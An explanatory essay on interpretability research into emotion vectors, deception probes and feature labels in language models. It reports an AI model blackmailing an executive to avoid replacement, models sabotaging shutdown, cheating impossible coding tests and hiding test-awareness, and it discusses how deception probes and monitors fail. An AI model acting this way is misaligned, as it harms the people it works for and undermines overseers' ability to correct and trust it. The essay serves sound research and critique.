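They also removed the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral dialogues, since those presumably reflect something other than emotion. Researchers can use each resulting vector as a probe, by measuring how strongly new text activates it, or as a steering vector.

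In unrelated documents, each vector activated most strongly on passages that illustrated the emotion it was named for. A subtler test changed only a number in a user's message, such as the amount of the painkiller Tylenol the user reported taking. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model's reply. A detector of emotional words could not have detected this difference, because the words stayed the same.

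Vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. The dimension along which they differ most, which accounts for 26% of the variation, corresponds to how pleasant an emotion is (valence). The next, which accounts for 15%, corresponds to how intense it is (arousal). Psychologists have long used the same two dimensions to describe human emotions. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in a human study, the first dimension correlated with their valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with their arousal ratings at 0.66.

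Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this match surprising, and they expect a much simpler model of word meanings to show something similar. The match isn't independent evidence about human emotions, because Claude learned from what people have written about them. At most, it shows that a system can learn this organisation from language without having a body.

### What steering changed

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

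The researchers then added a vector at the words describing an activity. The "blissful" vector raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that chose an activity half the time would choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlations.

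These were strong edits, half as large as a typical residual stream vector. They also changed how the model represented the activity's description, so they may have made the activity seem more or less pleasant without altering anything like a mood.

Much weaker edits changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail the executive. In another experiment, the model was asked to write code that met impossible requirements, and the researchers counted how often it cheated by writing code that passed the tests without doing the task. The table gives the results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, with edits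 a twentieth as large as a typical residual stream vector.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" or add "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The cheating result also held across a set of seven coding tasks. The cheating rate was about 5% when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they added it, both at twice the strength used in the table.

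These large effects don't look like the result of simply disturbing the model, because different emotions had different effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding a little "angry" increased it, but with a lot of "angry" the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The results for "calm" and "desperate" probably aren't independent, though. The "calm" vector lowers the probability of the word "desperate", so the two vectors may be partly opposite ends of one direction.

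The blackmail results also come from an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released model showed signs of recognising the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone in it. The steering experiments therefore show what the vectors can do in that scenario, but do not measure how often desperation leads to harm in ordinary use.

Steering away from unwanted behaviour also had side effects. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but with "loving" added it called his ability a gift. Subtracting these vectors made the model harsher.

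### Which parts of emotion the evidence covers

The word "emotion" covers several things that normally occur together in people. A frightened person recognises a threat, acts differently, has a faster heartbeat and feels afraid, and the fear usually lasts for a while. Finding some of these in a model doesn't show that the others are present.

| Part of the human concept | Evidence in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
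|---|---|
| Recognising when the emotion fits | Yes, including in situations that don't name it |
| Influence on choices | Yes, for the vectors and tasks tested |
| A state that lasts | Not found |
| Belonging to one individual | Not found |
| Changes in the body | None |
| Feeling | Not tested |

The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving character, the vectors track the character's grief and may then return to the tone of Claude's own reply. The model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but it uses the same representations whether the speaker is Claude, the user or a character in a story.

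Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt in dialogues where the emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the topic. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 71–83% of the time in four of the five conditions and 39% in the fifth, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training data, and they declined to call it a detector of lasting emotion despite its accuracy on the dialogues.

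The researchers call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that are modelled on how emotional people behave and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They say explicitly that this does not imply subjective experience. The name is defensible under that definition, but readers who see only the word "emotions" in a headline will probably take it to mean more.

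### Whether the vocabulary helps prediction

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues for using psychological words to describe models. A model first learns to predict human writing, and representing what people feel helps it do this well, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play an assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. On this account, knowledge of human psychology should help us predict what the model does, and people who refuse to use that knowledge will miss important behaviour.

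Anthropic adds that the word "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern of activity with demonstrated effects. This answers part of McDermott's objection, because it replaces an assumption with something others can test.

Suppose we apply his remedy and call the vector G0034. The researchers would still know that it comes from stories about desperate characters, that it becomes more active as the model repeatedly fails a coding test, and that adding it increases cheating. The name "desperate" adds expectations about situations they haven't tested. Some expectations of this kind have proved correct. The "desperate" vector increased blackmail and the "calm" vector reduced it, as their names suggest.

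Other results would have been harder to predict. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and the researchers suggest this happened because the model lost its hesitation. If blackmail had fallen instead, someone could have explained that by saying the model no longer panicked. A fairer test would ask people to predict the effects of new vectors before anyone runs the experiment. Some would see only the names, and others would see only passages that activate the vectors. If the names help, the people who see them should make better predictions.

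A different name may also suit the "desperate" vector better, because it might represent urgency or pressure as much as desperation. The blackmail scenario gives the model only minutes to act, and one of the coding tests requires an impossibly fast program. The vector also became active when the model was using up its token allowance, and "urgent" is among the words it makes more probable. Researchers could test this by comparing urgent but hopeful scenes, such as a runner sprinting towards a record, with desperate but slow ones, such as a prisoner losing hope over many years.

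### Honest text that looks deceptive

Lookalikes of this kind have already caused trouble for another psychological name, "deception". A deception probe is meant to detect whether a model is being deceptive. Deception normally means more than saying something false, since an actor, a translator or a person making a joke can do that without trying to mislead anyone.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on statements that the model completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues gave the probes text that resembled deception but involved no attempt to mislead the user. The table shows how often each probe wrongly flagged this text as deceptive (the false-positive rate).

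| Honest task | Instructed-statement probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting an actor's line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

A probe that flags nearly every sarcastic remark can't be detecting an intention to deceive. Gupta and colleagues think these probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes might detect the topic.

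None of these cues alone explains the whole pattern. The probes flagged recitals much more often than paraphrases or translations, though all three reproduced lies from the original role-plays, so false content can't be the only trigger. The rate for the alien may be low because its answers were true, since in the published example it correctly names Russia as the largest country. A mismatch in method could also be part of the problem, because the instructed-statement probe was trained on activations from unfinished statements, whereas the stress tests averaged its output over whole responses.

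Even much lower rates would be a problem if deception is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 95 of them but flags 5% of the honest ones. It will raise 495 false alarms, and only 16% of its warnings will be right.

These results apply to two probes on one model, as Gupta and colleagues say, and other probes may do better. But the results show why high accuracy on a dataset called "deception" doesn't justify calling the probe a deception detector.

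### Behaviour, consequences and causes

Gupta and colleagues think that many studies of deception, scheming and similar behaviour make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

- A behavioural claim concerns what a model does. For example, under certain prompts and a certain scoring rule, it makes false statements in 10% of its replies.
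- A functional claim concerns what the behaviour leads to, such as users coming away with false beliefs. Testing this usually requires people.
- A causal-mechanistic claim concerns why the behaviour happens. It requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

Researchers don't have to address these in order. For example, they can find the cause of a behaviour without knowing whether the behaviour harms anyone. "Functional" also means something different here than in "functional emotions", where it refers to effects inside the model and on its behaviour.

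In these terms, the steering experiments support a causal claim about particular vectors, while the deception probes show only a correlation. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best one for changing it. A probe can therefore still be a useful detector when steering along its direction fails, though the failure counts against the claim that the model uses what the probe detects.

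Psychological names make it easy to infer causes from behaviour too quickly. In one series of experiments, some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, and the researchers raised the possibility of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. This cast doubt on the proposed motive, but not on the claim that the models had interfered with the shutdown.

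The behaviour can also be difficult to measure. Many studies use another language model to judge whether answers are harmful or deceptive. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judge settings, the share labelled misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also examined DeceptionBench, a collection of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive. In 27 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the model would need in order to know it was deceiving anyone. One version tells the model to present a client's certificate for a charitable donation, without mentioning that the client never made the donation.

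Some researchers object that waiting for causal evidence could be dangerous if the possible harm is severe. Others say that words like "deception" are useful shorthand for communicating risks to policymakers. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring or further investigating a model, and they don't want researchers to give up such words. They ask researchers to define their terms in each study and state which kind of claim they are making. This seems right, since a developer can take precautions against a possible motive without claiming that the model has it.

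### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Interpretability researchers often use a language model to name features. A sparse autoencoder can extract tens of thousands of features from each layer, too many to label by hand, so the language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested such labels in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and the model wrote about a coffin. When they suppressed the feature, the model avoided that word and used others such as "casket".

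An intervention alone might not have exposed this mistake. If the researchers had used only sentences about coffee, the feature would have been active in the right places, and suppressing it would probably have removed the word "coffee". Both results would have seemed to confirm the label. The sentence about the funeral exposed the mistake because it separated the meaning from the spelling.

The label held up for a different coffee feature, in layer 18, which responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. But another feature in the same layer, labelled as representing exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography. Because the researchers chose these examples by hand, the examples can't be used to estimate what proportion of labels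 are wrong.

An even more basic control is to apply the same method to an untrained network. In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the thousands of comparisons, the analysis found "active" regions in its brain. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which found a similar problem with neural networks. Interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations even for random networks, and several internal mechanisms can fit the same inputs and outputs.

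If a method explains a trained and an untrained network equally well, the explanation can't be about what the network learned. Pink and colleagues controlled for this in their study of memory for order, and found little order information in a model with random weights. For the emotion vectors, researchers could run the same stories through an untrained copy of the network and check how much of the valence and arousal pattern remains. Some might remain, because stories about sad characters contain different words from stories about happy ones, even when the emotions aren't named.

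### Apes that seemed to use language

Psychologists have over-read behaviour before. In the 1970s several groups taught sign language to apes and reported that the animals could combine signs into something like sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the video recordings. He concluded in 1979 that many of Nim's signs imitated what his teachers had just signed, so the teachers had been prompting him without noticing.

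*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares this research with studies of "scheming" in AI, in which models appear to pursue hidden goals. According to Gupta and colleagues, the paper criticises both for attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and describing behaviour in terms of mental states that the evidence doesn't support.

The emotion study's most memorable evidence is a transcript in which the model writes "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" after researchers subtracted the "calm" vector. Readers may imagine what the speaker must be feeling, as they might with a striking sequence of Nim's signs. The blackmail rates under different kinds of steering are much better evidence, because they include the cases in which nothing dramatic happened. But the scenario itself may have cued the model, much as Nim's teachers cued his signs. The researchers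 wrote in a threat, a deadline and a compromising secret, and a model trained on many thrillers may predict what usually comes next.

The comparison also has limits, because interpretability researchers can add a vector to a model's activations and see how its behavior changes. The ape researchers had no equivalent way to test their interpretations of Nim's signing, so interpretability researchers have less excuse for relying on anecdotes.

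### Denying a capacity because it works differently

Caution about psychological names can also lead people to deny that a model has an ability it does have. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it. People may overlook something incidental that prevents a model from showing an ability, such as the misunderstood instructions in the N-back experiments. Or they may accept that the model succeeds at a task but deny that it has the ability because its method differs from the human one.

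A cash register that works in binary still adds, because adding doesn't require any particular method. Other words do imply something about how or why a thing happens. For example, a false statement made by accident isn't deception, even if it misleads people. So before rejecting a psychological name because a model lacks some feature of the human process, we have to ask whether that feature is part of what the word means or only part of how people do what it describes. The same test applies to the earlier objections to the labels "working memory" and "episodic memory".

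A brain sustains a mood through continuing activity and chemical changes. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens at any point, so it could respond consistently to bad news throughout a conversation without keeping a "sad" vector active continuously. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore suggest that persistent activity may be the wrong test for emotion in such a model.

A better test would put an upsetting event at the start of a conversation, follow it with a long stretch of neutral work, and check whether the event still influences the model's choices. Researchers could also block attention to the early passage. If the influence then disappeared, the model would have been retrieving the event as needed, and it would have a lasting disposition produced by a non-human mechanism.

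The lack of a body is harder to dismiss, because some theorists hold that emotions are fundamentally states of the body. On their view, a language model can't have emotions, whatever effects its vectors have. Others define emotions mainly by their causes and effects. More interpretability research won't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every result in the emotion study.

### Translating a model's activity into words

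Until recently, a mistaken name mostly affected how people understood a research paper, but it now also affects how developers supervise their models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. In one example, adding the "desperate" vector led the model to cheat while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical.

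Tools that translate internal activity into text are a promising response. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one made of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both models together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped to reveal cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

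This training rewards a description for helping the second model reconstruct the activation, not directly for being true. "The model is afraid of being caught" and "this passage is about someone who is afraid of being caught" might help equally well, but they would mean very different things to someone investigating an incident. Confusing them would repeat the mistake of the deception probes, and fluent sentences may make that mistake harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative over training, and they checked their main examples with other methods.

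Lindsey sees a need for interpretability both in monitors that inspect a model's activations directly and in investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. The exact wording of a description matters more for the investigations. A monitor that flags "desperation" can be useful even if it detects urgency instead, as long as developers know how often it raises false alarms and misses real problems. An investigator explaining why a model broke a rule needs the description to be right. If the explanation is that the model thought it was being tested, the investigator should rerun the task with the signs of a test removed, or with the activity corresponding to that thought suppressed, and see whether the model still breaks the rule.
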